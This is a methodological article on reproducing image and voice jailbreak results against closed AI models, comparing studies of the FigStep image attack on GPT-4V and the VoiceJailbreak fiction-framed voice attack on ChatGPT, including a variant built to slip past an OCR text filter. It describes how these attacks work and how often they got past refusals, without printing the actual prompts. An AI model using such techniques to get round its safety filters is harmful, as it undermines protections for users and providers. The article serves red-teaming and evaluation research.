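# Reproducing image and voice jailbreak results on closed AI models that change without notice

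## What a reproduction has to match

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce content its safety rules forbid. The first jailbreaks were handwritten text prompts, but researchers have also found ones that use pictures and speech, which assistants such as ChatGPT now accept. In an image jailbreak, a picture carries the forbidden request or something that weakens the model's refusal. In a voice jailbreak, a spoken prompt does this. Later testers often fail to find the effect that a paper reported. For example, researchers have measured one image attack twice on GPT-4V, the first version of GPT-4 that could read images, and re-tested a voice attack on ChatGPT after a year. Explaining such a disagreement requires knowing what the first test measured and which parts of it a second tester can hold constant.

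Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, an open benchmark for text attacks, define the attacker's task formally. Given a target model LLM, a harmful goal G, and a function JUDGE that decides whether a response fulfills the goal, the attacker looks for an input P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True.

In their setting, P is a string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. For an image or voice attack, P also includes the picture or recording. The definition of a jailbreak includes the judge, so two teams with different judges can disagree on whether the same response counts as one.

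The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of forbidden requests for which the judge counts the attack as a success. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, ran 17 attacks on eight models with 160 forbidden questions and calculated the rate as successes divided by queries. They also asked the questions without any attack. Llama 2, the most resistant of the eight models, still had a rate of 0.31, so an attack that scored 0.35 on it would have added very little. For most attacks they took one response per prompt, but for one they generated 50 responses and counted the attack as a success if any of them worked. The resulting ASR can be much higher than the per-attempt success rate, which is the chance that one try of an attack on one request works.

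Open-weight models are easier to test because anyone can download and keep their weights, the numbers that fix a model's behavior. But most of the public uses closed models, which are available only through the provider's app or its API, the interface that lets software send requests. A jailbreak of a downloaded model is weak evidence of what those users can get their assistant to do. Some researchers therefore test an open-weight control alongside the closed model, to see what results they get when the model doesn't change.

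### One request through a served system

When a tester uploads a picture with a line of text, the served system is everything between the upload and the reply, including the model.

A request sent through an app can reach a different model from one sent through an API. ChatGPT runs whatever model OpenAI currently assigns to it. Developers can reach that model under the name chat-latest, for which OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists six releases or updates between May 5 and November 24, 2026. Even two routes into the same API may differ. *OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior*, a forum post, reports substantial differences in some cases between OpenAI's older and newer interfaces, which the researchers had expected to behave the same. They suspected, but had not verified, that this affected only fine-tuned models (those a customer has trained further).

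A reproduction also has to match how the service processes the input. The service may shrink a large picture, and newer OpenAI models then read it in patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The amount of shrinking depends on the model and on a detail setting, whose default also varies by model. Under the rules in OpenAI's guide to image inputs, a picture of 2048 × 2048 pixels sent with the default setting reaches GPT-5.5 at full size and GPT-5.4 at 1600 × 1600. For speech, some assistants are cascaded voice systems, which transcribe speech to text, answer in text and read the answer aloud with a separate model. Transcription removes tone of voice, so an attack that depends on tone never reaches the model that answers. App users may have no way to tell how their assistant handles sound.

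An input filter, typically a separate classifier, may then block the request before the model reads it. Providers document few of the rules these filters apply, though OpenAI does disclose that its system blocks pictures of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots. A tester who gets a short refusal often cannot tell whether it came from a filter or the model.

If the request passes, the model reads it together with a system prompt, standing instructions that the user does not see. In an API test the researcher usually writes this prompt and can print it in the paper, but in an app the provider writes it and can reword it at any time. Chao and colleagues warn that changes to the system prompt, to the sampling, or to how software splits text into tokens can give "highly variable results".

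The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the service samples from these at random, so the same request can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Researchers often set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero. OpenAI does not allow custom temperatures for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it released in September 2026, so a tester cannot reuse that setting from an older paper. After sampling, an output filter may withhold the reply or cut it off. OpenAI also monitors Astra during some agent work and can stop a conversation for review.

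Once the served system replies, the researchers use their own judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, to decide whether the reply is harmful. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 jailbreak prompts and responses, added 100 benign examples, and compared six automatic judges with the experts' majority vote. Agreement ranged from 56% for a rule that matches set phrases to 90.7% for Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with a tailored instruction. The phrase-matching rule wrongly flagged 64.2% of the harmless cases, and Llama Guard, a purpose-built safety classifier, missed 60.9% of the harmful ones. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time, which is a rough upper limit for any judge. Judges can also become unavailable. One of the six was the closed model GPT-4-0613, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists for shutdown on October 23, 2026.

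### What a model name fixes

A dated identifier, or snapshot, is a model name that includes a date or version and is meant to point to one fixed model. An alias is a name without a date, which the provider can point to a newer model at any time. On January 13, 2026, OpenAI moved the alias gpt-realtime-mini, a small voice model, from an October 2025 snapshot to a December 2025 one. A paper that gives only the alias and no test date could therefore be about either model. Testers could still call the October snapshot by its full name until OpenAI shut it down on July 23, 2026.

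A model name without a date can be either an alias or a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company's model names from the Claude 4.6 generation onward have no date, but each refers to one fixed snapshot, while the older claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated version. Google gives two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a name ending in "latest". It says its stable models "usually don't change", a weaker commitment than Anthropic's.

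A silent update is an unannounced change to the served system. Some providers have reserved the right to make such changes. Google told developers in older documentation that it could replace an experimental model with another "without prior notice". Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model name but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change. For jailbreak tests, these changes may matter more than the fixed weights, because an attack has to get past the safety classifiers as well as the model.

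A tester can also miss an announced change if the model's name stays the same. On March 13, 2026, OpenAI repaired GPT-5.4's image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers the model can use, and told developers that they needed to do nothing. On September 25, it fixed an image encoding fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and recommended that developers rerun their evaluations. Image attacks tested on these models before the fixes were run against somewhat different systems with the same names.

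### The same inputs or the same method

Testers can repeat a jailbreak experiment in two ways. In a fixed-input re-test, they resend the original attack images, audio or text unchanged. In a method re-run, they apply the attack procedure again to make new inputs for the current target. Many procedures adapt to the target, for example by having a second model rewrite the prompt after each refusal. With these procedures, the two tests can give very different results.

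A failed re-test with fixed inputs shows only that those inputs no longer work on the system as the tester accessed it. The provider may have trained the model on them, or a change in image resizing may have spoiled them, while fresh inputs from the same procedure would still work. Chao and colleagues point out that attacks prepared against an undefended model give only a lower bound on a determined attacker's success rate against the defended one. The same reasoning applies to old inputs sent to an updated assistant.

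A failed re-run of the method is better evidence than a failure of the old inputs that the target has become harder to attack, provided that the tester ran the same method. This is often doubtful. Chu and colleagues, for example, could not get the source code for one attack, so they used a template printed in its paper. That was reasonable, but it leaves unclear how closely their version matched the original. A re-run can also fail on an unchanged target because it used fewer queries or a weaker helper model. If the old inputs fail but the re-run succeeds, the weakness is still there and only those inputs have stopped working.

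Neither test is possible once a model has been shut down. OpenAI shut down gpt-4-vision-preview on December 6, 2024, and gpt-4o-audio-preview on May 7, 2026. The company gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but says it may give as little as two weeks for preview models.

Image and voice inputs are harder to reproduce exactly than text. A reader can copy a text prompt from a paper character by character, but a picture in a paper has usually been compressed and rescaled, and an app may re-encode it on upload. These differences can be invisible and still alter what the model receives. Pola, in *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, measured the effect of the detail setting alone on GPT-5.5, which scored 79.0% on a benchmark of questions about images with the default setting and 65.2% with the low one. This is a vendor's test of accuracy,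 not safety, but a shift of nearly 14 points from one setting would be large in a jailbreak study as well. For voice, a tester who plays a recording to a phone adds the effects of a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. A paper can print only the transcript and some description of the speaker, so without the audio file a second team has to record its own version.

### Rival explanations for a failed reproduction

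The table lists ten reasons why a second test may find a lower success rate than the first. Several can hold at once.

| Explanation | What differed | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Model changed | The provider replaced or retrained the model behind the name | Test the old snapshot, if it still runs |
| Filter changed | A classifier before or after the model became stricter | Separate blocked requests from written refusals, where the service marks them |
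| Processing differs | Resizing, encoding or transcription altered the input | Fix file format, size and detail setting |
| Access route differs | One team used the app, the other an API | Run both routes on the same day |
| Chance | Random sampling favored one run | Repeat every request many times |
| Number of attempts | One team allowed more tries per request | Compare per-attempt success rates |
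| Judge | The teams counted success differently | Score all saved responses with both judges |
| Question set | One team's requests were milder | Reuse the set and report the rate without any attack |
| Inputs missing | The second team rebuilt the attack from a description | Obtain the original files |
| Original result wrong | The first team made an error in code or scoring | Run the original code on an open-weight control |

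The explanations in the lower half concern the researchers' own choices, which also affect text attacks on unchanging models. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that turns attack papers into runnable code, attributes part of the difficulty to "subtle choices in inference, refusal evaluation, and automated judging".

Suppose that a paper reports success on 70 of 100 forbidden requests and that a test one year later finds 28 of 100. It is tempting to conclude that the provider fixed the weakness, and a changed model or a new filter would indeed produce these figures. So would a change of judge. Imagine that the assistant gave the same 100 responses on both occasions and that 20 of them were truly harmful. At the error rates that Chao and colleagues measured, the phrase-matching rule would flag about 18 of the harmful responses and 51 of the harmless ones, for a total near 70. Llama 3 70B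 would flag about 19 and 9, for a total of 28. (This assumes that the error rates carry over to a new set of responses, which they may not do exactly.)

The number of attempts could also account for most of the gap. If each try has an independent 28% chance of success, four tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.72⁴, or about 73%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap at 100 requests, but many tests are smaller. With ten requests per test, a drop from 7 successes to 3 looks similar, but a gap at least that wide would occur about 18% of the time (by Fisher's exact test) even if nothing had changed.

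Saved responses and a log of attempts would let a later reader check whether the judge or the number of tries explains a different result. They would not show whether it was the model or a filter that the provider had changed, because either change can produce the same refusal.

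## An image attack on GPT-4V, measured twice

FigStep is an image jailbreak that puts a forbidden request into a picture as text and sends the picture with a harmless typed instruction. A model trained to refuse typed requests may not refuse the same words in an image. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) reported an attack success rate of 34% on GPT-4V. *Red Teaming GPT-4V* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested the same attack on GPT-4V some months later and reported 0.07%. The two teams used different questions, judges, numbers of tries and ways of accessing the model. Both also attacked open-weight models, so we can estimate how much of the drop came from their methods.

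### The original test and the text-reading filter

Gong and colleagues had GPT-4 write 500 forbidden questions, 50 on each of ten topics, and called the set SafeBench. Seven topics cover content such as malware, fraud and hate speech. The other three are legal, financial and medical advice, which OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies restricted. For GPT-4V, the team sampled 50 questions, five per topic, and sent them through the ChatGPT website, and people scored the responses.

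A question counted as a success if at least one of several responses answered it. The team normally took five responses per question but took ten for the 34% figure, so 17 of the 50 questions worked at least once in ten tries. They also tested FigStep-Pro, a variant with an extra step meant to get the picture past a filter that reads text in images, and report five tries for it. They do not give a separate number of tries for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model they added to the comparison.

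| Target | Typed question, no attack | FigStep | FigStep-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 18% | 34% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 48% | 62% |

Nine of the 50 questions worked on GPT-4V when simply typed, and FigStep raised that to 17 (34%). If FigStep had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 11% of the time (by Fisher's exact test), so the result is weak evidence that the original FigStep did better than plain typing. FigStep-Pro succeeded on 35 questions with half as many tries, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

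OpenAI announced the text-reading filter when it launched GPT-4V. Its system card, published in September 2023, describes using optical character recognition (OCR) to extract any text from an image and then scoring that text for forbidden content. Gong and colleagues mention the filter without dating it, but their earliest dated examples, from October 30, 2023, already include FigStep-Pro, the variant built to get around it. The arrival of the filter therefore cannot explain why later testers found a smaller effect.

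OpenAI could still have made the filter stricter, or trained the model to refuse such images, after the first tests. Gong and colleagues sent OpenAI their results and the detailed procedure before they submitted the paper.

### The re-test in early 2024

Chen and colleagues collected 1,445 harmful questions from earlier datasets, including SafeBench, and sent them to gpt-4-vision-preview, the version of GPT-4V that OpenAI offered through its API. Most of these questions were not in SafeBench, so the team must have made new FigStep images for them, which makes the test at least partly a method re-run. They score one response per question and do not mention repeated tries. They give no test dates, and the closest they come is a reference to OpenAI's model documentation, which they consulted on February 10, 2024.

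They used two automatic judges. Llama Guard flagged only one of GPT-4V's responses to FigStep, or 0.07%. The other judge counts every response without a refusal phrase such as "I cannot" as a success, which gave 8.73%. When the same questions were typed as plain text, the two judges gave 0.00% and 9.11%. FigStep therefore made almost no difference on GPT-4V by either judge.

Six of the twelve published percentages for FigStep, including the 8.73%, are impossible with 1,445 questions, but all twelve are possible with 1,467. The team apparently ran a slightly different set of questions from the one they describe. This hardly affects the result, but a later tester who followed the description exactly would not be repeating the same test.

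### The same attack on open-weight models

LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images, can serve as the open-weight control. Both teams attacked it with FigStep, along with MiniGPT4 and CogVLM, two other open-weight models. (They may have used different releases of CogVLM.)

| Target | Gong and colleagues: people as judges, any of several tries | Chen and colleagues: Llama Guard | Chen and colleagues: no refusal phrase |
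|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.0% | 25.90% | 99.93% |
| CogVLM | 87.0% | 16.36% | 100.00% |
| MiniGPT4 (Vicuna-7B) | 68.0% | 35.99% | 99.86% |
| GPT-4V | 34.0% | 0.07% | 8.73% |

For the three open-weight models, Gong and colleagues used all 500 SafeBench questions and five tries. The two teams' results for LLaVA differ by 58 points in one direction or 16 in the other, depending on which of Chen and colleagues' two judges is used, even though both teams tested the same weights. Chen and colleagues scored the same responses with both judges, so the 74-point gap between their two figures is entirely due to the judge. LLaVA almost never used a refusal phrase in reply to a FigStep image, so the phrase list counted nearly every reply as a success.

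The choice of judge also changes which model looks most vulnerable. Human judges found FigStep least effective on MiniGPT4, because many of the model's replies were meaningless or made up, but Llama Guard rated the same model the most vulnerable of the three. One team's figures can therefore be converted into the other's only approximately.

Part of the disagreement concerns what counts as forbidden. Gong and colleagues compared two volunteers' scores for one LLaVA model with GPT-4's and found that they differed mainly on legal, financial and medical advice. In one of their examples, the human reviewers counted a legal contract drafted by LLaVA as a successful jailbreak, but an AI judge did not. The reviewers' reason was that the policy restricted unsupervised legal advice. The three advice topics make up 30% of the SafeBench questions and about 10% of the questions Chen and colleagues list.

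The sample of 50 questions also adds some noise. Gong and colleagues tested three open-weight models on both the sample and the full set of 500, and FigStep's success rates differed by 4 to 7 points. For plain typed questions, the larger LLaVA model's success rate was 32% on the sample and 45% on the full set. Sampling could therefore move the GPT-4V figures by several points, but it could not reduce 34% to near zero.

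The LLaVA results also make the low GPT-4V result more credible. FigStep raised LLaVA's rate above that for typed questions under both judges that Chen and colleagues used, from 17.93% to 25.90% with Llama Guard and from 73.96% to 99.93% with the phrase list. Their version of the attack evidently worked on LLaVA, so a broken implementation is unlikely to explain why it produced no gain on GPT-4V.

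### The published images, sent again

In *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a fixed-input re-test by sending the FigStep images that the original team had released for SafeBench through the API to gpt-4-vision-preview and GPT-4o. Their references list access dates of May 26 and 27, 2024. They scored every response with four judges: a list of refusal phrases, Llama Guard, ChatGPT with written instructions, and GPT-4o with written instructions. The table shows averages calculated from their results for each of the ten topics.

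| Condition and judge | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep, refusal phrases | 25.8% | 49.6% |
| FigStep, Llama Guard | 0.4% | 6.6% |
| FigStep, ChatGPT | 9.2% | 20.2% |
| FigStep, GPT-4o | 7.8% | 24.0% |
| Typed question, GPT-4o | 14.6% | 16.2% |

Ying and colleagues trust the GPT-4o judge most because it sees both the request and the response. But its instructions tell it to record a failure only if the response is related to the request and contains nothing unsafe. If the judge followed them literally, it would count a harmless reply on the wrong subject as a successful attack.

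On GPT-4V the attack did worse than plain typing. The rate for questions about illegal activity fell from 40% to 6%, and for adult content from 52% to 8%. Ying and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added defenses against this kind of attack, perhaps by detecting the wording that usually accompanies the images, but they could not check this. They also warn that their results do not rule out that FigStep worked on GPT-4V when the original paper appeared, since OpenAI may have changed its protections since then.

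To illustrate the reversal, they set up GPT-4o on Coze, a third-party platform for building chatbots, where it gave a harmful answer to the typed question but refused the FigStep version. This is an odd result to rely on, because FigStep raises the average rate on GPT-4o in their own API figures. The example also went through Coze's system, so it is not good evidence about OpenAI's API.

For GPT-4o, the re-test agrees with the original better than its conclusion suggests. The re-test paper calls the attack largely ineffective against both models, but on GPT-4o the rate rose from 14% to 48% for malware questions and from 12% to 48% for fraud questions. The overall rate rose from 16% to 24%, and Gong and colleagues also report a rise, from 28% to 48%. The re-test's figures would be expected to be lower because it tried each question once rather than several times.

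Ying and colleagues also tested a second image attack, using the published pictures from the MM-SafetyBench benchmark, which combine a generated image of the harmful subject with some text. With GPT-4o as the judge, the attack lowered GPT-4V's jailbreak rate from 16.6% to 6.1% for hate speech and from 26.6% to 13.0% for physical harm. For legal questions, the rate was 94% on GPT-4V and 97% on GPT-4o, compared with 8% and 4% with the FigStep images. They attribute the high legal rates to milder questions and to the benchmark's recommended rule, which counts a legal answer as a failed jailbreak only if it includes a disclaimer.

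In one of their arguments against FigStep, they seem to confuse the two attacks. They cite a hate speech rate of only 3.6% on GPT-4o, but their FigStep results list 22% for that topic. The 3.6 figure is the gain in percentage points they measured for hate speech with the MM-SafetyBench pictures.

### What is left for a change at OpenAI

The rates of 34% and 0.07% differ by a factor of almost 500. The number of tries accounts for some of this. If every question had the same chance p of working on each of ten independent tries, then

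1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.34,

which gives p ≈ 4.1%. This is the lowest average per-attempt rate that fits the original result. Any unevenness between questions pushes the average up, and if the same 17 questions had worked on every try, it would be 34%.

The choice of judge accounts for another part of the difference. On LLaVA, Llama Guard flagged 25.9% of responses, while people counted 84% of questions as successes, so its rate was about 31% of theirs. The re-test by Ying and colleagues suggests that Llama Guard catches far less on GPT-4V. It flagged 2 of 500 responses to the FigStep images, about 5% of the 39 successes that the GPT-4o judge counted. Fourteen of those 39 were legal, financial or medical answers, and Llama Guard flagged no response on these topics from either model.

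These figures give a rough forecast of how many of 1,467 responses Llama Guard would have flagged if GPT-4V had not changed. Chen and colleagues found one flagged response.

| Average per-attempt rate | Llama Guard catches 31% | Llama Guard catches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% (all questions equally easy) | 18 | 3 |
| 10% | 45 | 8 |
| 34% (the same questions work every time) | 154 | 26 |

Differences in method probably explain most of the factor of 500, leaving a factor somewhere between one and a few dozen for a real difference in the system. At the low end of that range, repeated tries and the choice of judge explain the whole gap, since a test that should find three successes on average will find one or none about a fifth of the time. That would require all the questions to be equally easy, which is unlikely because success rates on other models vary widely by topic. With a per-attempt success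 rate of 10%, the test should find eight successes on average, and it would rarely find only one by chance. The calculation also assumes that the model was about equally likely to answer questions from either set, which nobody has checked.

The comparison with typed questions is better evidence for such a difference, because each team presumably scored both conditions in the same way. Gong and colleagues found that FigStep raised GPT-4V's rate, Chen and colleagues found no change, and Ying and colleagues found that FigStep lowered it. A stricter judge would lower both rates but would not normally reverse their order. Unequal numbers of tries could reverse it. If Gong and colleagues gave the typed questions fewer than ten tries, the rise from 18% to 34% could come from the extra tries rather than the attack.

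Even if the difference is real, it may not be due to a change over time. Gong and colleagues used the ChatGPT website, while both later teams used the API. The website and the API may have had different filters or system prompts, and nobody can check now because gpt-4-vision-preview no longer runs.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Ying and colleagues tested FigStep-Pro, so they did not check its 70% result on GPT-4V. Their low figures concern only the original attack, for which the evidence was weak from the start.

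## A voice attack on ChatGPT, re-tested a year later

All the teams that tested FigStep knew they were attacking GPT-4V, but the target is less clear for an early jailbreak of ChatGPT's voice mode. *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported a 77.8% success rate for VoiceJailbreak, which puts a spoken request inside a short piece of fiction. About a year later, *AHELM* (2025), a benchmark for models that accept sound, tested two dated GPT-4o audio models on a set of prompts based on that paper. The models refused 97.8% and 99.4% of the time. *AHELM* suggested that OpenAI might have patched the weakness, but the two tests also differed in the voice system, the scoring and possibly the prompts.

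### Thirty questions played to a phone

In May 2024, OpenAI offered ChatGPT's voice mode only in its app, so Shen and colleagues had to run their test by hand. They chose 30 forbidden questions, five on each of six topics: illegal activity, hate speech, physical harm, fraud, pornography and privacy. OpenAI's text-to-speech model turned the questions into recordings, and a laptop played them to a phone about 10 cm away. Two of the authors judged whether each response answered the question and discussed the unclear cases.

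The table gives the main results. The counts follow from the published rates and the number of questions.

| Spoken input | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 7 of 30 | 23.3% |
| Question inside a known text jailbreak, read aloud | 5 of 150 | 3.3% |
| Question reworded as an instruction, without the fiction | 9 of 30 | 30.0% |
| VoiceJailbreak, first prompt, in one turn | 18 of 30 | 60.0% |
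| VoiceJailbreak, first prompt, over two turns | 22 of 30 | 73.3% |
| VoiceJailbreak, all three prompts, over two turns | 70 of 90 | 77.8% |

The paper's summary presents the result as a rise from 3.3% to 77.8%, which makes the attack look stronger than it was. The 3.3% is the success rate of five older text jailbreaks read aloud, which did worse than plain questions. They took 171 seconds to speak on average, and the app sometimes began to reply during a pause, before the recording reached the question. Most of them got a short refusal even when the team attached a harmless arithmetic problem. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had an undisclosed safeguard that recognized jailbreak wording.

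Plain questions are a fairer baseline, and VoiceJailbreak still more than tripled their success rate. The rewording may explain part of the gain, since some of the new versions ask for something milder than the original question. But the reworded questions alone succeeded only 30% of the time, and a gap as wide as the one between 9 and 22 successes would arise by chance well under 1% of the time, so the fiction evidently helped. The benefit of a second turn is much less certain, because a gap like the one between 18 and 22 successes would arise by chance about 41% of the time.

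Some of the questions are also mild. One asks for the names of adult performers, and another asks what kind of content promotes discrimination. An assistant could answer either without doing much harm, which helps explain why seven plain questions worked.

The number of tries behind each result is uncertain. Shen and colleagues mention about 1,000 voice conversations, but their tables account for only a little over 500. They used two test accounts, so they may have run every trial on both. They don't explain how they would have combined two runs that disagreed. If they counted a trial as a success when either run succeeded, the reported rates would be somewhat higher than the per-attempt rates.

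They finished testing in ten days and observed no updates to the model during that time. A short test period makes a change less likely, but the paper gives no method for detecting one.

### The voice system behind the app

Shen and colleagues describe their target as GPT-4o's new voice mode, in which a single model takes in sound and can respond to tone and emotion. OpenAI announced this mode in May 2024 but only began rolling it out to ChatGPT users, as Advanced Voice Mode, on July 30, about two months after the paper appeared.

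Until then, the voice button in the app opened an older system. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the original ChatGPT Voice as a cascade of three models. Shen and colleagues knew about the cascade but thought it applied only to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they selected GPT-4o in the app, they almost certainly got the old cascade with GPT-4o as the language model in the middle.

One of their own results fits this reading. They played the plain questions in a neutral, a female and a male voice, and the success rate on each of the six topics was the same for all three. A system that passes on only a transcript should behave this way, because the three recordings become nearly the same text. This inference would be weak without the release dates, because a model that takes in sound directly might also ignore the speaker's voice, and two voices could have the same success rate on a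 topic while succeeding on different questions.

Even in a cascade, a recording played through a loudspeaker can be transcribed differently from one playing to the next. Two of the paper's screenshots show the same opening recording, transcribed once with commas and once as separate sentences.

The paper tested the wrong target, which weakens its conclusion that GPT-4o's voice mode opens a new surface for attacks. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways an audio attack can work, including through the meaning of the words, the style of speech and artifacts in the sound signal. VoiceJailbreak relies on the meaning of the words, which survives transcription, so its success in May 2024 was mostly a success against GPT-4o as a text model. That result gives little information about whether a model that takes in sound directly is easier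 to break.

### The AHELM re-test

*AHELM*, by researchers at Stanford, the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Hitachi America, compares 14 audio models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with three cascaded systems the researchers built. Each cascade connects an OpenAI speech recognizer to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safety is one of the benchmark's ten areas, and the safety test uses material from the VoiceJailbreak paper.

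The team ran its experiments between February 16 and June 1, 2025. It called the closed models through their APIs, using dated or numbered model names. Every model got one try per prompt at temperature zero, with replies limited to 200 tokens. The score is the share of prompts that a model refused. According to the benchmark's overview, a language model does the safety scoring.

| System | How it handles speech | Refusal rate |
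|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio, October 2024 | One model takes in sound | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o Audio, December 2024 | One model takes in sound | 99.4% |
| Whisper with GPT-4o, November 2024 | Cascaded | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro 001 | One model takes in sound | 51.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 | One model takes in sound | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 preview | One model takes in sound | 53.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio (open-weight) | One model takes in sound | 46.7% |
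| Qwen2.5-Omni (open-weight) | One model takes in sound | 51.1% |

The paper does not give the number of safety prompts or identify which VoiceJailbreak materials they came from. The smallest number of prompts that could produce the published rates for all 17 systems is 180, six times the original 30 questions. The paper's only example is a plain question about removing watermarks from images, in its original wording.

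Several sets of 180 prompts would fit. The table applies the 2024 success rates to three of them to show what share of attempts would have failed on the system Shen and colleagues tested.

| Possible set of 180 prompts | Share that would have failed in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 30 plain questions in six voices | 77% |
| 30 plain questions and 150 spoken text jailbreaks | 93% |
| 90 plain questions (three voices) and 90 VoiceJailbreak prompts | 49% |

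If the second set is right, the OpenAI models in AHELM had a refusal rate only about 5 or 6 percentage points above the 2024 system's rate of failing to answer, and the benchmark never tested VoiceJailbreak itself. If the third set is right, the gap is about 50 points and something important changed. The AHELM website publishes the prompts and the models' raw outputs, so a reader can check which set the team used. Until someone does, the two papers' headline figures of 77.8% success and 99.4% refusal shouldn't be treated as results for the same attack.

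### Was it a patch?

Even if AHELM did include the VoiceJailbreak prompts, the difference in scoring would not explain the gap. Shen and colleagues counted responses that answered the question, while the AHELM team counted refusals. A reply that neither refuses nor answers is a failed attack in Shen and colleagues' scoring but not a refusal in AHELM's, so the refusal rate should be lower than the failure rate for the same responses. With refusal rates of 97.8% and 99.4%, attacks on the two GPT-4o audio models could have succeeded at most 2.2% and 0.6% of the time.

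The judge could still have made mistakes, for example by treating an answer that opens with a warning as a refusal. The AHELM team compared a GPT-4o judge with human ratings and found exact agreement on 50.8% of 197 responses, but that check used a five-point accuracy scale and reference answers, so it doesn't measure how well a judge recognizes refusals. The Qwen results give some reassurance, because the judge found refusals in only about half of those models' replies and so was not seeing them everywhere. They also show that the recordings were usable. Since the Qwen weights are public, a later team can repeat this part of the test exactly. Shen and colleagues tested no open-weight model, so no control links the two studies.

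The number of turns can explain only part of the gap. AHELM's prompts appear to be single recordings, while VoiceJailbreak works best over two turns. In the original test, using one turn instead of two lowered the first prompt's success rate from 73% to 60%. If all three prompts' success rates fell as much, and half of AHELM's set was VoiceJailbreak, the 2024 system would have failed on about 60% of the 180 prompts, far below 98%.

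The change from app to API is harder to assess. OpenAI's system prompt in the app may have encouraged a relaxed, conversational style, whereas AHELM added only a short written instruction to listen to the recording and reply. Nobody has tested the effect of the system prompt. The app's suspected jailbreak filter would have made attacks harder there, and the API received each recording whole, without the pauses that spoiled some attempts on the phone. Both differences should have made the API easier to attack, so they cannot explain its higher refusal rate.

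OpenAI's move from a cascade to Advanced Voice Mode, a model that takes in sound, isn't enough to explain the disagreement about VoiceJailbreak. AHELM's Whisper cascade has the same basic design as the system that Shen and colleagues attacked, and it refused 98.9% of the prompts. The benchmark's other two cascades refused 97.8% and 98.9%. All six OpenAI systems in the benchmark refused between 174 and 179 of the 180 prompts, whichever way they handled speech.

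This also makes a voice-specific patch less likely. If OpenAI did fix something, the fix worked on a text model that received only transcripts. Later safety training could have had this effect, and OpenAI had the chance to respond directly because Shen and colleagues informed the company before publishing. But the AHELM team tested only one version of the GPT-4o text model, from November 2024. Running the same recordings through the May 2024 version would have shown whether the text model became stricter in between. Without that comparison, a change in the model and a difference in the prompts are about equally plausible explanations for the results.

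A high refusal rate also applies only to the attacks tested, and the AHELM team tried each prompt once. Best-of-N, an attack that retries many altered versions of a request, has succeeded against a GPT-4o voice model through OpenAI's live-speech interface, the Realtime API. In *JALMBench*, a newer benchmark, Peng et al. compared eight attack methods, four that began as text attacks and four as audio attacks, on 12 audio models. They found that safety training on text carries over to speech only in part, and that general-purpose content filters improved safety only slightly. AHELM's near-perfect scores for OpenAI's models therefore shouldn't be read as a general result about voice. Feng and colleagues add that studies of audio jailbreaks are hard to compare because their assumptions about the attacker and their test procedures differ so much.

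### Gemini became less likely to refuse

AHELM also contains a cleaner comparison between two versions of one Google model. Gemini 1.5 Pro 001, released on May 24, 2024, refused 92 of the 180 prompts (51.1%). Version 002, released four months later, refused 47 (26.1%). This drop is too large to be due to chance.

This comparison avoids most of the problems with the GPT-4o comparison. The same team sent the same prompts to both versions and scored the answers under the same rules, and the version numbers identify which model gave each answer. The fall in refusal rates therefore very probably reflects a difference between the two services. That difference could be in the model's training or in the new version's default filter settings. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish between these or show how many of the extra answers were harmful.

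Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, changed less over the same period. Its refusals fell from 57 to 48 out of 180, and a gap of that size would occur by chance about 35% of the time. The two GPT-4o audio versions differ by three refusals. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash from December 2024 and the regular release from February 2025 differ by one.

The Gemini 1.5 Pro result shows that an update can also make a model easier to attack. If a team had found the attack on version 001 and re-tested it on 002, it might well have reported a higher success rate and concluded that its own version of the attack was better. Someone who knew the model only as "Gemini 1.5 Pro" would have had no reason to suspect that a model update caused the increase.

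### GPT-Live and the background model

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began replacing Advanced Voice Mode in ChatGPT with GPT-Live. Advanced Voice Mode works in turns, using silence to detect when the user has stopped talking. GPT-Live is full duplex, so it can listen and speak at the same time. It decides many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. For questions that need a web search or longer reasoning, it passes the work to a second model in the background and speaks the result when it is ready.

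| Voice system | How it works | Model that writes or speaks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Voice Mode (the original ChatGPT Voice) | Three models in a chain, one turn at a time | A text model, which OpenAI has changed over time |
| Advanced Voice Mode (from July 30, 2024) | One model for sound, one turn at a time | The voice model |
| GPT-Live (from July 8, 2026) | Listens and speaks at once | The voice model, with help from a background model |

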